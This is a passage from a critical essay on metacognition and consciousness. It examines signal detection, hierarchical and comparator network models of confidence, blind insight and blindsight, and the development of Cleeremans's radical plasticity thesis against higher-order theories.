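|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 4 | 0.13 | 0.032 |
| Two channels | 10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Hierarchy | 12 | 0.69 | 0.057 |

The hierarchical models did best, even after allowing for how many of them there were. The best of them had a weight of 0.26, about twice that of the best single-signal model (0.13) or the best dual-channel model (0.14). It was also the only one of these three to account for the students' ratings distinguishing their correct answers from their errors less well than their accuracy predicted. The standard single-signal model requires meta-d′ to equal d′, but the students' meta-d′ was lower at every delay. Maniscalco and Lau report that their conclusions hold when they include all 59 students.

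The time between naming the shape and rating it averaged less than half a second, and it did not correlate with the estimated loss of evidence. This makes it less likely that the evidence had just faded while the students were pressing the first key.

A more serious difficulty is that a hierarchy and a single signal can produce identical ratings. In the winning model, the later stage receives the evidence x multiplied by a factor k, which depends on the delay, plus some random noise e. It reports a clear view if the result exceeds a cut-off c. For any k above zero,

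kx + e > c is the same condition as x > (c − e)/k

The second version has no later stage. The system applies a cut-off directly to the original evidence, but the cut-off varies randomly between trials and is further out at delays where k is small. We can't tell from the ratings which of these systems produced them.

Maniscalco and Lau prefer the hierarchy because they assume that people use the same cut-offs at every delay. They have good reasons to assume this, since the delays came in random order and people in an earlier experiment needed between 8 and 22 trials to adjust their cut-offs after a change in difficulty, even with advance warning. But the case for a later stage depends on this assumption. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, reject the corresponding interpretation of earlier results with this kind of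 mask. If people judge visibility by one feature of the display at short delays and by another at long ones, their ratings can differ even if no evidence was lost between two stages.

### Confidence without accuracy

In the masking experiment, people's ratings were less informative than their answers. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) looked for the opposite: people whose answers were no better than chance, but whose confidence still separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

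Neither a single signal nor a hierarchy should allow this. Suppose grammatical and ungrammatical strings are equally common and produce the same distribution of evidence. Whatever the evidence, the string is then equally likely to be of either kind, so any answer has a 50% chance of being right. A bet based on that evidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and neither can a later stage that receives a copy of it.

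Scott and colleagues pooled eight experiments on artificial grammar learning, with 450 students. The students memorised strings from one of two grammars, then judged 60 or 64 new strings, half from each grammar. After each judgement they rated their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Some students score badly through bad luck and do better later, so Scott and colleagues selected students on one set of trials and tested them on another. They first selected students who were at or below chance in the first half, but these students were above chance in the second half, with a d′ of 0.20. Selecting on the first three quarters worked better, leaving 33 students whose d′ in the last quarter was −0.06.

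In that last quarter they were right 50% of the time when they expressed some confidence and 42% when they said they were guessing. Their type 2 d′ was 0.23, significantly above zero and about the same as that of 165 students who could do the task. Scott and colleagues call this blind insight. They simulated two ways a single signal might have produced the result by accident: unequal variability in the evidence for the two kinds of string, and a decision criterion that shifted between trials. The first produced a type 2 d′ as high as the observed one in 1% of simulated experiments, and the second produced a type 1 d′ as low as zero in 0.2%.

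The evidence is only moderately strong, since each of the 33 students contributed just 15 or 16 judgements to the test and the p-value was 0.028. The pattern is also odd, because the students were not especially accurate when they were confident. Their insight showed only in their guesses, which were wrong 58% of the time, more often than chance. So if the effect is real, the students had some information about the grammar that affected their confidence but that they failed to use in their judgements.

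Timmermans and colleagues, who already knew of the finding in 2012, took it to suggest that only dual-channel models are general enough. But a single system that holds two cues can produce the same result. A student might judge strings by a useless cue, such as whether they contain a favourite letter, while also having a sense of familiarity that points to the right answer 60% of the time. If she feels confident when the two cues agree, her judgements are right 50% of the time overall, but 60% when she is confident and 40% when she isn't, which gives a type 2 d′ of about 0.5. She lacks a sensible decision rule, but both cues could be in the same network.

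The comparator network could in principle show blind insight, because it represents the first-order network's error as a pattern and can use details that the answer ignores. Scott and colleagues note that it did something similar during training on the blindsight task, but only briefly, whereas they regard the human effect as stable. The comparator didn't reproduce blind insight in the simulation of the grammar task, where they had found the effect in people, because the network's type 2 sensitivity rose together with its type 1 sensitivity.

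The same person may also have more than one source of confidence. Lucie Charles and colleagues found that participants could detect their own errors on digits they reported not seeing, and proposed separate conscious and unconscious systems for evaluating decisions. The review *Working Memory and Consciousness* describes a later study in which people with schizophrenia were impaired at conscious evaluation but monitored their errors normally when they were not conscious of the stimulus. If both systems can influence a bet, people may use more than one of the three routes.

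### A criterion in the wrong place

Ko and Lau (2012) use signal detection theory to explain blindsight. They propose that the patient's criterion for reporting a stimulus is too high for the signals she has after her injury. Suppose that before the injury the evidence averages 0 when there is no light and 4 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1. A sensible criterion for reporting a light is 2. After the injury, a light produces evidence of only 1 on average, but the criterion stays at 2, so the patient reports only 16% of the lights. If an experimenter asks which of two places contained the light, though, she can pick the place with more evidence and be right 76% of the time.

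This patient has lost signal strength and failed to adjust to the loss, but she has not lost a connection to a second network. The example reproduces the best-known feature of blindsight, because the patient denies seeing what she can locate.

However, a fixed cut-off doesn't reproduce everything, because it leaves sensitivity unchanged wherever it is placed. *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* reports a test of a patient who was blind in half of his visual field. His sensitivity, measured separately from his criterion, was significantly higher when he had to choose between alternatives than when he had to say whether a stimulus was there. Healthy people showed no such difference. GY's bets on weak stimuli also had no type 2 sensitivity, which a strict criterion alone can't explain.

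A cut-off that is unstable as well as misplaced would help with both problems. Someone choosing between two places can compare them without a cut-off, but someone answering "yes" or "no" needs one. If the cut-off varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1, as much as the evidence itself, a true d′ of 1 will look like 0.71 in the yes-or-no task but will be unaffected in the two-place task. Variation in the cut-off for betting lowers type 2 sensitivity in the same way, though it would have to be very large to bring GY's down to zero. Maniscalco and Lau's models with randomly varying visibility criteria fitted their data poorly, but those data came from healthy students.

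A separate dispute is whether this explains blindness or only how patients respond. Ko and Lau said that the experience of blindsight patients was too hard to define to model formally, so they modelled detection criteria and confidence ratings. *Deflating inflation* objects that they assume without argument that such responses reveal what patients experience. Ian Phillips, who thinks blindsight is degraded conscious vision, regards a strict criterion as a fact about how patients report. Michel and Lau reply to him in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that some effects on the criterion may be perceptual. The equations would be the same whether a criterion determined what a person sees or only what she is willing to say.

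### One network that decides and bets

Timmermans and colleagues complain that signal detection models describe betting without explaining it, because the modeller has to choose the criteria, and they want a model that learns. Song et al., in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (2017), built one that learns to bet without a second-order network.

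Their decision network is recurrent: its units feed back into one another, so it can add up evidence over time. It receives noisy evidence for "left" and "right" and must choose between them after a delay. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. On a random half of the trials, a third option with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 appears during the delay, after the stimulus has gone. If the network has a probability p of being right, choosing a side earns p on average, so it should take the sure option whenever p is below 0.7. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had given monkeys the same task in 2009.

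The network learned from reward alone, with no target for when to take the sure option, and it learned to take that option more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it had the sure option and declined it, it was more accurate than on trials without the option, as the monkeys were. Song et al. infer that its choice depended on its uncertainty on the particular trial, rather than just on a rule about which stimuli are hard. This is much better evidence than the digit-betting network provided, since that network could do well by keeping track of which digits were easy.

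Song et al. used a second network during training. This value network takes the decision network's activity and choices as input and predicts the coming reward. The difference between the predicted and actual reward guides changes to the decision network's weights. Without the value network, learning was much less reliable, though it sometimes succeeded. This kind of arrangement is known as an actor-critic model, and Timmermans and colleagues noted that their own design resembles it.

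But the decision network places the bets, and it would still choose the sure option when uncertain if an experimenter removed the value network after training. A separate observer may therefore be very useful while a network learns to bet, but unnecessary afterwards. Training may also have produced a group of units inside the decision network that act as a second-order network. In that case, the boundary between the two networks in the Brussels models would be a convenience for the modeller, and a brain could perform the same function without that boundary.

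### Perception and hallucination

Cleeremans has another argument for a second network that doesn't depend on bets. Suppose a first-order network has learned to name digits, and an experimenter leaves the input blank but sets the hidden units to the pattern that a 3 normally produces. The output units receive what they would receive from a real 3, so the network outputs "3" and can't distinguish perceiving a 3 from hallucinating one. Timmermans and colleagues say that a second-order network whose input is the whole first-order network could learn to make this distinction, though the group's simulations did not include such a task.

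The argument is right about the first-order network, but it applies equally to a second network whose only input is the first network's hidden pattern. Adding a second network is therefore not enough to tell a hallucinated 3 from a real one. The hidden pattern is the same in both cases, so the second network would place the same bet.

A comparator could detect the difference, since the input is blank and the output is not. It can do this because it has access to both the input and a later state, but a single network can have that access too. One could add a "nothing there" output unit to the digit network, connect it to both the input and hidden units, and train it to respond when the hidden pattern has no support in the input. If anything that compares two states of a network counts as a second-order network, then this unit is one. But then the claim that the distinction requires a second-order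 network would be true by definition, and it would give us no reason to look for a separate system in the brain.

Comparison with the input would miss a hallucination that began in the input units, just as it can miss errors caused by noise there. In practice, a system might also not need the comparison. Cleeremans's example assumes that the false pattern is identical to the real one, but imagined patterns may be weaker or less detailed than perceived ones. If so, any network that reads the hidden units could learn to tell them apart, and so could an extra output unit in the first-order network. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) describes a similar theory, perceptual reality monitoring, in which a mechanism in the brain estimates how strong a representation is and whether it came from the world or from the brain itself. A hallucination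 occurs when the mechanism misclassifies internal noise as real. The theory has to allow for such errors because people who hallucinate often can't tell that they are doing so.

### From bets to wiring

We can use bets to infer what information they are based on. When bets distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than accuracy predicts, as in the masking experiment, some information has been lost or used badly. When they distinguish them even though accuracy is at chance, as in blind insight, the bets draw on information that the decision failed to use. When bets are as good as accuracy predicts, all three accounts can explain them. None of these results determines the number of networks, because one network can hold several cues and two networks can share the same cue.

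Interfering with the brain is a more direct test. Maniscalco and Lau cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex made people's visibility ratings less informative without affecting their accuracy. Song et al. cite one in which inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, disrupted animals' reports of confidence but not their decisions. These results suggest that some brain tissue contributes to confidence without being needed for the decision, which no one could establish from a betting score alone. The results fit a hierarchy well, but they would also fit a single large network in which some units matter mainly for the bet.

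Even if we knew how the deciding and betting parts of the brain were connected, we might still not know why someone bets badly. Peters and Azimi Asrari write that researchers have proposed "a veritable zoo" of computations behind confidence. They argue that a full explanation must also specify what goes into the computation, what the resulting representation encodes and what rule turns it into a report. They propose that the brain combines a current estimate of how noisy its perception is with a learned expectation of how noisy it usually is. They cite work by Winter and Peters (2022) in which simple errors in the noise expected at the centre of the visual field compared with its edges could explain why people's reports don't match their accuracy. A patient whose expectations still came from healthy vision might make the same kind of error, and she would then bet badly even if every connection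 between the two parts was intact.

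## The claim that brains learn to be conscious

A patient who still expects her vision to be as reliable as it was before her injury has failed to learn something about herself, and she may bet badly as a result. According to the radical plasticity thesis, learning about oneself not only improves bets but is necessary for a brain to have any experiences at all.

### How the formula changed

In 2007 Cleeremans and colleagues claimed that an information-processing system has experiences if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, repeated the claim and explained the theory behind it at greater length.

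Taken literally, the formula would count some artificial networks as conscious. One of the second-order networks of 2007 learned to copy the state of a digit recogniser, and if the two networks count as one system, that system had learned about its own representations. The Brussels group didn't think it was conscious. Just before stating the formula, they had added that the system must care about what happens to it, with behaviour rooted in emotional motives such as surviving or finding food, but they left this requirement out of the formula itself.

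In 2011 Cleeremans added the requirement that a system learn about its representations in a way that gives them value for it. He also stressed that the brain's theory about itself is non-conceptual, so an animal or a baby could have one without having the concept of a mental state.

Later papers do not all include the value condition. In 2012 Timmermans and colleagues described caring as no less crucial than metarepresentation, but in 2014 Cleeremans repeated the 2007 formula, which lacks the value condition. This may not have been a change of mind, because he first submitted the 2014 paper in February 2011, before the revised formula appeared.

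In *Learning to be conscious* (2020), Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues renamed the theory the self-organizing metarepresentational account and dropped "if and only if". They wrote that experiences occur only in those who have learned to know that they have certain states, and who have learned to care about some states more than others. But caring isn't on their list of what an organism needs to be conscious, which consists of enough processing power to simulate some of its own workings, systems that continuously learn to predict future states, and a social environment rich enough to build models of itself from. CORDIS's *The Radical Plasticity Thesis*, a summary of the European research project on the theory, doesn't mention caring as a condition either.

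Cleeremans's latest work gives value a different role. He and the neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry argued in 2022 that experience gives mental states intrinsic value. They suggested that experience might be "a mental currency of sorts" that would let a person compare things as different as a meal and a concert (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's Functional Value*). In *The value of consciousness* (2025), Moncoucy, Cleeremans and two co-authors add that some organisms act for reasons of their own, even when doing so threatens their existence. They argue that experience has a value for these organisms that we can't always reduce to evolutionary usefulness.

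| Year | What experience requires | Role of value |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, 2008 | Learning about one's own representations | Required in the text but not in the formula |
| 2011 | Learning about them so that they acquire value | Part of the formula |
| 2012 | Learned redescription, including models of other people | As crucial as metarepresentation |
| 2014 | Same as 2007 | Absent from the formula |
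| 2020 | Learning to know one's states and to care about some more than others | Required, but missing from the list of conditions for organisms |
| 2022, 2025 | No new formula | Something that experience provides |

### Why a talking thermostat is not aware

A thermostat switches on the furnace when a room gets cold, and a Venus flytrap closes when something moves on its leaves. Both are sensitive to their surroundings, but Cleeremans holds that neither is aware of anything, because awareness requires a system to know that it is sensitive. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that even a thermostat might have a very simple kind of experience. Cleeremans answers that a thermostat doesn't know that it detects temperature and doesn't care whether the room is hot or cold.

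He supports the link between awareness and self-knowledge by pointing to how we judge other people. If someone acts on information but can't report having it, we say their knowledge was unconscious. This is a sensible way to judge people, but it doesn't refute Chalmers, who could reply that the thermostat has an experience without knowing that it does. Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on intuition when they say such devices have no experiences.

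In 2011 Cleeremans considered a thermostat that an engineer could easily program to announce the temperature and what it was going to do about it. He thinks it would certainly not be conscious, because the announcements would be an extra process added to the switching. It would come closer if it had learned to care about some temperatures more than others.

If we share his intuition, the talking thermostat shows that reporting one's own state isn't enough for consciousness. But this thermostat has neither learned about itself nor come to care about anything, so the example doesn't show which of the two it needs. Four invented thermostats separate them:

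| | Does not care about temperature | Has learned to prefer some temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed to report its states | Fails both formulas (the talking thermostat) | Fails both formulas, though Cleeremans thinks it is closer |
| Has learned to report its states | Meets the 2007 formula but not the 2011 one | Appears to meet both |

The thermostat at the bottom left could contain a small second-order network that had learned from feedback to signal when its readings were unreliable. Few people would call it conscious, yet it would satisfy the 2007 formula. The thesis therefore relies mainly on the value condition to exclude simple machines.

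Cleeremans argues for the value condition by comparing a person who sees a patch of red with a camera that records it. The patch might remind the person of a dress her date wore to a school dance, or make her vaguely anxious. The camera has no such associations, and no colour matters to it. Cleeremans thinks that what it feels like to see red consists entirely of learned associations and the emotions attached to them. He admits that we can imagine an agent that has both and still experiences nothing, but he thinks any real agent with motives it had developed itself would have experiences much like ours.

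This account fits a smell that brings back a childhood kitchen better than it fits an unfamiliar shade of orange. The orange looks some particular way even to someone who associates nothing with it. Cleeremans can reply that the brain also learns how similar its representations are to one another, so a new orange has a place between red and yellow from the start. But then similarity would explain how the shade looks, and emotion would have little to do with it.

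He also begins the 2008 chapter by agreeing with Chalmers that experience is something over and above computation. Yet learning, redescription and valuation all look like kinds of processing. By 2020 he and his colleagues were answering the objection that their theory describes only a mechanism by saying that a scientific explanation of consciousness can't do more than that. This position is defensible but hard to reconcile with the premise he started from.

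### From implicit to automatic knowledge

According to Cleeremans, a representation can become conscious only if it is of sufficient quality, which depends on its stability, strength and distinctiveness. Stability is how long a pattern of activity lasts. Strength is how many units take part in it and how active they are. Distinctiveness is how little it overlaps with the patterns for similar things.

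Suppose that early in training three hidden units respond to a handwritten 3 with activities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and to an 8 with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. A common measure of overlap, the cosine, is 1 for patterns with the same proportions and 0 for patterns that share no active units. For these two patterns it is 0.99. After more training, the activities might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the 3, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for the 8. The cosine is now 0.24, and another network could tell the two patterns apart much more easily.

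But the total activity for the 3 has also dropped, from 1.8 to 1.1. The representation has become more distinctive and, by this measure, weaker. Cleeremans puts strength, stability and distinctiveness on a single scale of quality but gives no rule for combining them, so we can't tell from the theory whether this 3 has become more or less available to consciousness.

Cleeremans distinguishes three stages as the quality of a representation rises with practice. Implicit representations are weak. They can influence behaviour alongside other information, but the system can't control them because it can't yet identify them as distinct. Explicit representations are strong enough to determine a response alone, and the system can control them and put them into words. Automatic representations are so strong that the system has trouble stopping them. Someone learning to read might first pick up regularities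 in spelling without realising it, then sound out words deliberately, and finally be unable to look at a word without reading it. Cleeremans applies the same scale to childhood development and to the fraction of a second in which a single perception forms.

He explains the middle stage by how useful control is. A weak representation can't do much harm, and long practice has usually made an automatic one reliable. In between, a representation is strong enough to cause mistakes but not yet reliable enough to trust, so control matters most at this stage. Addiction is one exception, because the automatic response is harmful.

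The 2008 chapter draws this as three curves. Potency, the power to influence behaviour, rises with quality. Availability to control rises and then falls. Availability to experience is the sum of the other two. Some invented values show how this works:

| Quality of representation | Potency | Control | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (implicit) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate (explicit) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
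| Very strong (automatic) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Experience peaks in the middle here because control falls by 0.7 between the last two rows while potency rises by only 0.4. If control had fallen by only 0.3, automatic skills would be the most conscious. The fading of awareness with practice therefore follows from the shapes Cleeremans chose for the curves. He justifies adding the curves by an intuition about what enters experience. To test the idea, an experimenter would have to measure potency and control separately and use them to predict what people report.

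High quality isn't enough to make a representation conscious either. People who are concentrating on one thing can miss something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the 2008 chapter, Cleeremans groups this with blindsight, where he thinks good representations may fail to become conscious because they are cut off from other parts of the brain. The group's 2010 simulation of blindsight instead modelled poor representations, by adding noise to the input.

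### Redescription and the three loops

On this theory, a good representation becomes conscious when another representation is about it. Cleeremans and colleagues illustrate the idea with three neurons. Neuron A drives neuron B, but neither represents this link. A third neuron, C, can represent it through its own activity, which other parts of the brain can then use. Their main example is intention. The supplementary motor area regularly becomes active before the primary motor cortex, and then the person moves. They suggest that if the brain learns and represents this regularity, the person experiences the earlier activity as an intention to move.

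The three-neuron example leaves out the hardest part, which is how C could represent the link between A and B. If C fires whenever both are active, it detects only that they are active together. To represent the link, C would have to respond differently when A drives B than when something else activates both.

Cleeremans himself asks why adding a second unconscious representation should help if an ordinary representation isn't conscious on its own. He replies that metarepresentations inform an agent about its own states, so that it can come to understand its own workings. This explains why metarepresentations would be useful, but not why the states they represent should feel like anything.

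Cleeremans also needs to say which redescriptions count, because every layer of an ordinary network recodes the layer before it. If any recoding were enough, Hinton's family-tree network would be a candidate for consciousness. In 2011 he therefore required the redescribing system to be outside the causal chain from stimulus to response. By 2020 he and his colleagues had left open whether this independence is necessary. They cite the psychologist Josef Perner's definition, according to which a metarepresentation represents a representation as a representation. This definition excludes ordinary layers in principle, but it provides no way to recognise a metarepresentation in a network or a brain.

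In 2012 Timmermans and colleagues added an account of how brains come to redescribe themselves through three loops of prediction. In the inner loop, the brain learns to predict how activity in one of its regions will affect another. In the perception–action loop, a person learns to predict how her actions will affect the world. In the self–other loop, she learns to predict how other people will respond to her. People are harder to predict than objects because their responses depend on states she can't observe. To anticipate whether her brother will be angry if she takes his toy, a child needs some model of what he wants. Once she has a model of what it is to be an agent, she can apply it to herself.

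Timmermans and colleagues call the self–other loop constitutive of conscious experience, and say that the inner loop depends on the other two. As evidence, they cite Leonhard Schilbach and others, who combined the results of many brain-imaging studies and found two regions involved in social cognition, emotion and undirected thought. These were the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and the precuneus, towards the back. Both overlapped with areas that another study had found to differ between people with good and poor insight into their own performance.

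This overlap is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Each region contains many neurons that could serve several purposes, and even a shared mechanism wouldn't show that self-knowledge develops out of knowledge of others. If the loop is part of what consciousness is, a child who survived without ever dealing with another agent would have no experiences at all. The imaging results fit equally well with the more modest idea that social life helps people understand experiences they would have had anyway.

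### Three claims in one slogan

"We learn to be conscious" could mean that learning causes awareness to develop. It could also mean that awareness is impossible without learning, or that being conscious of something consists in having a learned redescription of it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

If awareness consists in learned redescription, and the word "learned" is taken seriously, then awareness has to be like sunburn. A lamp might damage the skin in exactly the same way as the sun, but the burn wouldn't be sunburn, because being caused by the sun is part of what sunburn is. Awareness might instead be like muscle strength. Exercise makes muscles grow, but a drug might too, and a muscle's strength depends on its present tissue, however it got that way. In that case, learning would only be the usual cause of awareness. Even if learning were necessary for awareness,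 awareness might not consist in it, just as people need oxygen to stay conscious but consciousness doesn't consist in oxygen.

Cleeremans and colleagues partly separate these claims. They say that learning shapes experience, and then make what they call the more radical claim that experience wouldn't occur without learning. In 2014 Cleeremans went further and described plasticity and learning as "constitutive of what makes us conscious", because our mental life gets its subjective character from our experiences with ourselves and other people. That may well explain why your experience of red differs from mine, but it doesn't show that someone with no such history would experience nothing.

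The formulas also differ over whether the learning has to continue. The 2007 formula requires only that a system has learned about its representations, while the 2020 list calls for systems that continuously learn. Suppose a drug stopped every connection in your brain from changing for ten seconds but let signals pass as usual. You would remain conscious under the 2007 formula but might not under a strict reading of the 2020 list, although you could presumably go on talking about what you saw.

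### Does training change awareness?

Timmermans and colleagues cite work by Schwiedrzik and colleagues, who found that with practice, people became better at telling apart masked stimuli like those Maniscalco and Lau used, and more aware of them. This supports the claim that awareness can develop through learning. However, performance and awareness rose together, so better vision might explain both.

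In a single-signal model, practice can increase reports of awareness without teaching a person anything about her own representations. Suppose a stimulus produces evidence averaging 0.5 standard deviations above the noise, and she says she saw something whenever the evidence exceeds 1 standard deviation. She will report seeing 31% of the stimuli. If practice raises the average to 1.5 and her cut-off stays the same, she will report seeing 69%. To separate an effect on awareness from one on performance, an experimenter would have to make the stimuli harder after training until accuracy returned to its earlier level, and then see whether people still reported more awareness.

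The grammar experiment by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey comes closer to this design. Volunteers who had learned the rules saw the strings more briefly, which kept their accuracy no higher than before, but their type 2 d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

This is the best evidence here that learning can affect awareness separately from performance, if we accept bets as a measure of awareness. But the volunteers learned the rules of the grammar, which are facts about the world. They could then check a string against a rule instead of relying on a hunch, and a judgement based on a rule is easier to assess. The experiment doesn't show that they learned to redescribe the representations they already had. The same problem arises with Persaud's card players, who bet better after answering questions about the decks.

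Timmermans and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people learned to distinguish smells they previously could not tell apart. The learning was aversive, meaning that it involved something unpleasant, which fits Cleeremans's view that we learn about things that matter to us. But the experiment is evidence about discrimination, and a network with no second-order part can also learn to discriminate better when errors are penalized.

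In a third experiment, by Mealor and Dienes, people had to make a decision and judge it at the same time, before a deadline. They became worse at identifying their correct responses, and their accuracy also fell, but only on trials where they said they were sure. Timmermans and colleagues suggest that disrupting metacognition interfered with the decision. The result supports their view that awareness takes time to develop within a single trial, but the deadline didn't change what people had learned.

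Cleeremans and colleagues point out that wine tastes different to an expert than to a first-time drinker. Practice can also remove things from awareness. Skilled readers who count the letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of" because they no longer attend to such words. Tickling yourself has little effect because your brain has learned to predict the result. All of these people were conscious before this learning, so the examples show that learning changes what people experience, but not that it makes them conscious.

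The more radical claims have much less support. Cleeremans and colleagues concede that evidence of the brain learning about itself is scant. The one study they mention suggests that the brain anticipates which of its regions will need more energy, but the brain could do that without forming representations of its own representations. CORDIS reports that the project ran about 20 experiments on different aspects of the theory, but the CORDIS summary includes none of the results.

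One of the theory's assumptions makes it difficult to test whether learning is necessary for awareness. Cleeremans holds that learning is mandatory, so that all neural processing changes the brain a little. If so, every living brain has learned something, and experimenters can't compare ordinary brains with one that hasn't. They can compare people who have learned more or less about a particular kind of representation, but that only tests whether learning affects awareness, not whether awareness could exist without it.

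### Newborns and animals

A newborn cries when a nurse pricks her heel. The baby has had almost no interaction with other people and little time to learn about her own states. If she feels pain, either she has already learned enough to be conscious or the thesis is false.

Cleeremans can reply that both learning and awareness come in degrees, and that the brain is already active and changing before birth. A newborn might therefore have faint or simple experience that becomes richer later. This reply is more convincing for the 2007 formula than for the later versions, which require models of other agents.

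Timmermans and colleagues suggest that caretakers help to fill this gap. A parent who says "that hurt, didn't it?" interprets the child's state for her, and so provides a metarepresentation that she lacks. This may well help the child learn to understand pain. But the metarepresentation is in the parent's brain, and Cleeremans and colleagues describe higher-order theories as placing both representations in the same brain. It would also be strange if a baby's pain became conscious because someone else had noticed it.

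They also cite work by Sid Kouider and colleagues on a neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants. Even if the marker is reliable, it can't settle the question, because an infant old enough for such a test has already learned a good deal. To challenge the claim that learning is necessary, researchers would need evidence of experience before any relevant learning, and they don't agree on how to recognise experience in someone who can't report it.

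Animals raise a similar problem. Cleeremans assumed in 2008 that some animals have experiences, and in 2020 he and his colleagues left the question of which ones to further research. Mammals and birds that grow up with parents and siblings could meet the 2020 paper's social condition. An octopus hatches without a parent to care for it and spends most of its life alone. It must predict what crabs and predators will do, which might count as a self–other loop. But the paper emphasises agents like oneself, and an octopus has few opportunities to learn from other octopuses. If octopuses feel pain, the social condition is either wrong or much easier to meet than the paper suggests.

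### Innate knowledge and a duplicate that never learned

Evolution might have built some metarepresentations into the brain. An animal could be born with one circuit that signals tissue damage and another that represents the first circuit's activity and how reliable it is. The 2010 comparator networks already had something similar in their fixed comparison.

The best reply is that much of what we represent is learned. No gene could specify a redescription of your representation of your neighbour's face, because your brain didn't have that representation until you met her. So redescriptions of learned contents must be at least partly learned too. But this reply doesn't work for pain or hunger, which a brain might represent in much the same way from birth.

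Cleeremans's wording allows for innate redescription. In both 2007 and 2014, he wrote that conscious representations acquire their role through "learning, adaptation, and evolution". If evolution can help produce that role, we need a reason why it couldn't occasionally produce it alone.

The claims differ more sharply in a stranger case, in which lightning happens to assemble a perfect physical copy of you. The copy has your connections, your preferences and your brain's theory about itself, and it complains about the cold exactly as you would. But it has just come into existence, so it hasn't learned anything. Taken literally, the 2007 and 2011 formulas imply that it has no experiences.

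Cleeremans could accept this and say that consciousness, like sunburn, requires the right history. He would then have to allow that two brains could be in exactly the same state, and do exactly the same things, although only one of them was conscious. The copy would also begin to learn about itself immediately, so it might become conscious a moment later without any noticeable change in what it said or did.

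Alternatively, he could say that the copy is conscious because it has the kind of structure that learning normally produces. This is more plausible, and it fits his view that consciousness depends on mechanisms in the brain. But he would then have to give up the claim that learning is necessary in principle. Brains would acquire the right structure by learning, but the structure itself would make them conscious.

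An engineer can train an artificial network for a month and then load its weights onto a second computer in minutes. Whether the second network inherits the first one's past matters only if consciousness depends on a network's history, rather than on its structure alone.

### Skills that no longer need attention

Practised skills appear to contradict the slogan, because people are often less aware of walking or typing after years of learning than when they started. Cleeremans replies that awareness of an automatic skill becomes optional. If you stumble, for example, you suddenly notice how you are walking. Automatic representations are high-quality, so they remain available to consciousness even though they are seldom its focus.

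This reply is sound about availability, but being able to become conscious of something isn't the same as being conscious of it. A person who drives home while thinking about dinner may have excellent, well-learned representations of the road and still experience very little of it. To experience the road at that moment, she needs a current metarepresentation as well as past learning.

The 2007 and 2011 formulas can't express this difference because they define which systems have experiences, not which of a system's states are conscious. The driver has learned about her own representations, so the formulas correctly classify her as conscious. To explain why she is conscious of dinner and not of the road, Cleeremans has to rely on attention and redescription while she is driving, and learning plays a smaller part in the explanation.

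### Does caring presuppose experience?

The value condition excludes thermostats and cameras only if caring means more than responding differently to good and bad outcomes. Many simple programs respond in this way. For example, the decision network that Song et al. trained changed its behaviour to earn more reward. If this counts as caring, machines can easily meet the value condition.

Cleeremans and colleagues clearly want something more demanding. They say that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, doesn't act for reasons of its own. But if caring means that things feel good or bad to the system, then the value condition assumes what the theory is meant to explain, because a system could have experiences only if it already had some.

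The 2020 paper comes close to this circularity when it says that conscious agents care about the phenomenal states they are in and must learn which ones they want. A phenomenal state is one that feels like something, so an agent can't care about such states before it has any. The more recent idea that experience provides value makes the problem worse if Cleeremans also keeps the 2011 condition, because experience and value would then depend on each other.

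He could try to avoid the circle by saying the two develop together. A young animal might start with unfelt signals that steer it towards food and away from damage. As its brain learned to redescribe these signals and the states that triggered them, it would come to represent some of its own states as good or bad. On this view, caring in the full sense begins with that redescription, and nothing has to feel good beforehand. Cleeremans and colleagues describe the three loops as tangled, each depending on the others, but they don't explain how unfelt value would become felt.

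Moncoucy and her co-authors suggest a way to recognise the more demanding kind of caring from behaviour. They argue that subjective value can be a target of behaviour as well as a driver of it. Hunger drives an animal to eat, but a person may go to a concert for the sake of the experience. An organism that sought out certain states of its own, even when doing so made it somewhat less likely to survive, would then be a better candidate for experience than one that only pursued food.

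That is better than leaving "caring" undefined, but some existing learning programs also seek out particular internal states. They reward themselves for being surprised, so they pursue novelty even when it brings no other reward. Either these programs care about their own states in the relevant sense, or defenders of the theory still need to explain what the programs lack without mentioning how anything feels.

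## Whether these networks meet the conditions of higher-order theories

Even if we knew what it takes for a system to care about its states, we would still need to know what it takes to represent them. For this part of the thesis, the Brussels group relies on higher-order theories. In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues looked for a mechanism that could implement Rosenthal's theory, and in 2010 Pasquali and colleagues wrote that redescription by a second-order network probably forms the core of such a mechanism. But higher-order theorists disagree about what a higher-order representation must be like, and some of their conditions are much harder for a small network to meet than others.

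### A thought that one is in a state

On Rosenthal's theory, a state is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about it. The thought must be occurrent, meaning she is having it now and isn't just disposed to have it. It must be assertoric, so wondering whether she is in the state isn't enough. Its content must be that she herself is in that state. It must also not seem to her to depend on inference. If a friend points out that she keeps slamming doors, and she concludes that she must be angry, her thought is true but doesn't make the anger conscious.

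A bet is occurrent, since the first-order network's present activity determines which betting unit is more active. A high bet is also roughly assertoric. In the digit-betting and comparator models, the second-order network learned to bet high on correct answers, so a high bet resembles an assertion that the answer is right. A low bet, however, could mean that the answer is wrong or only that it is doubtful.

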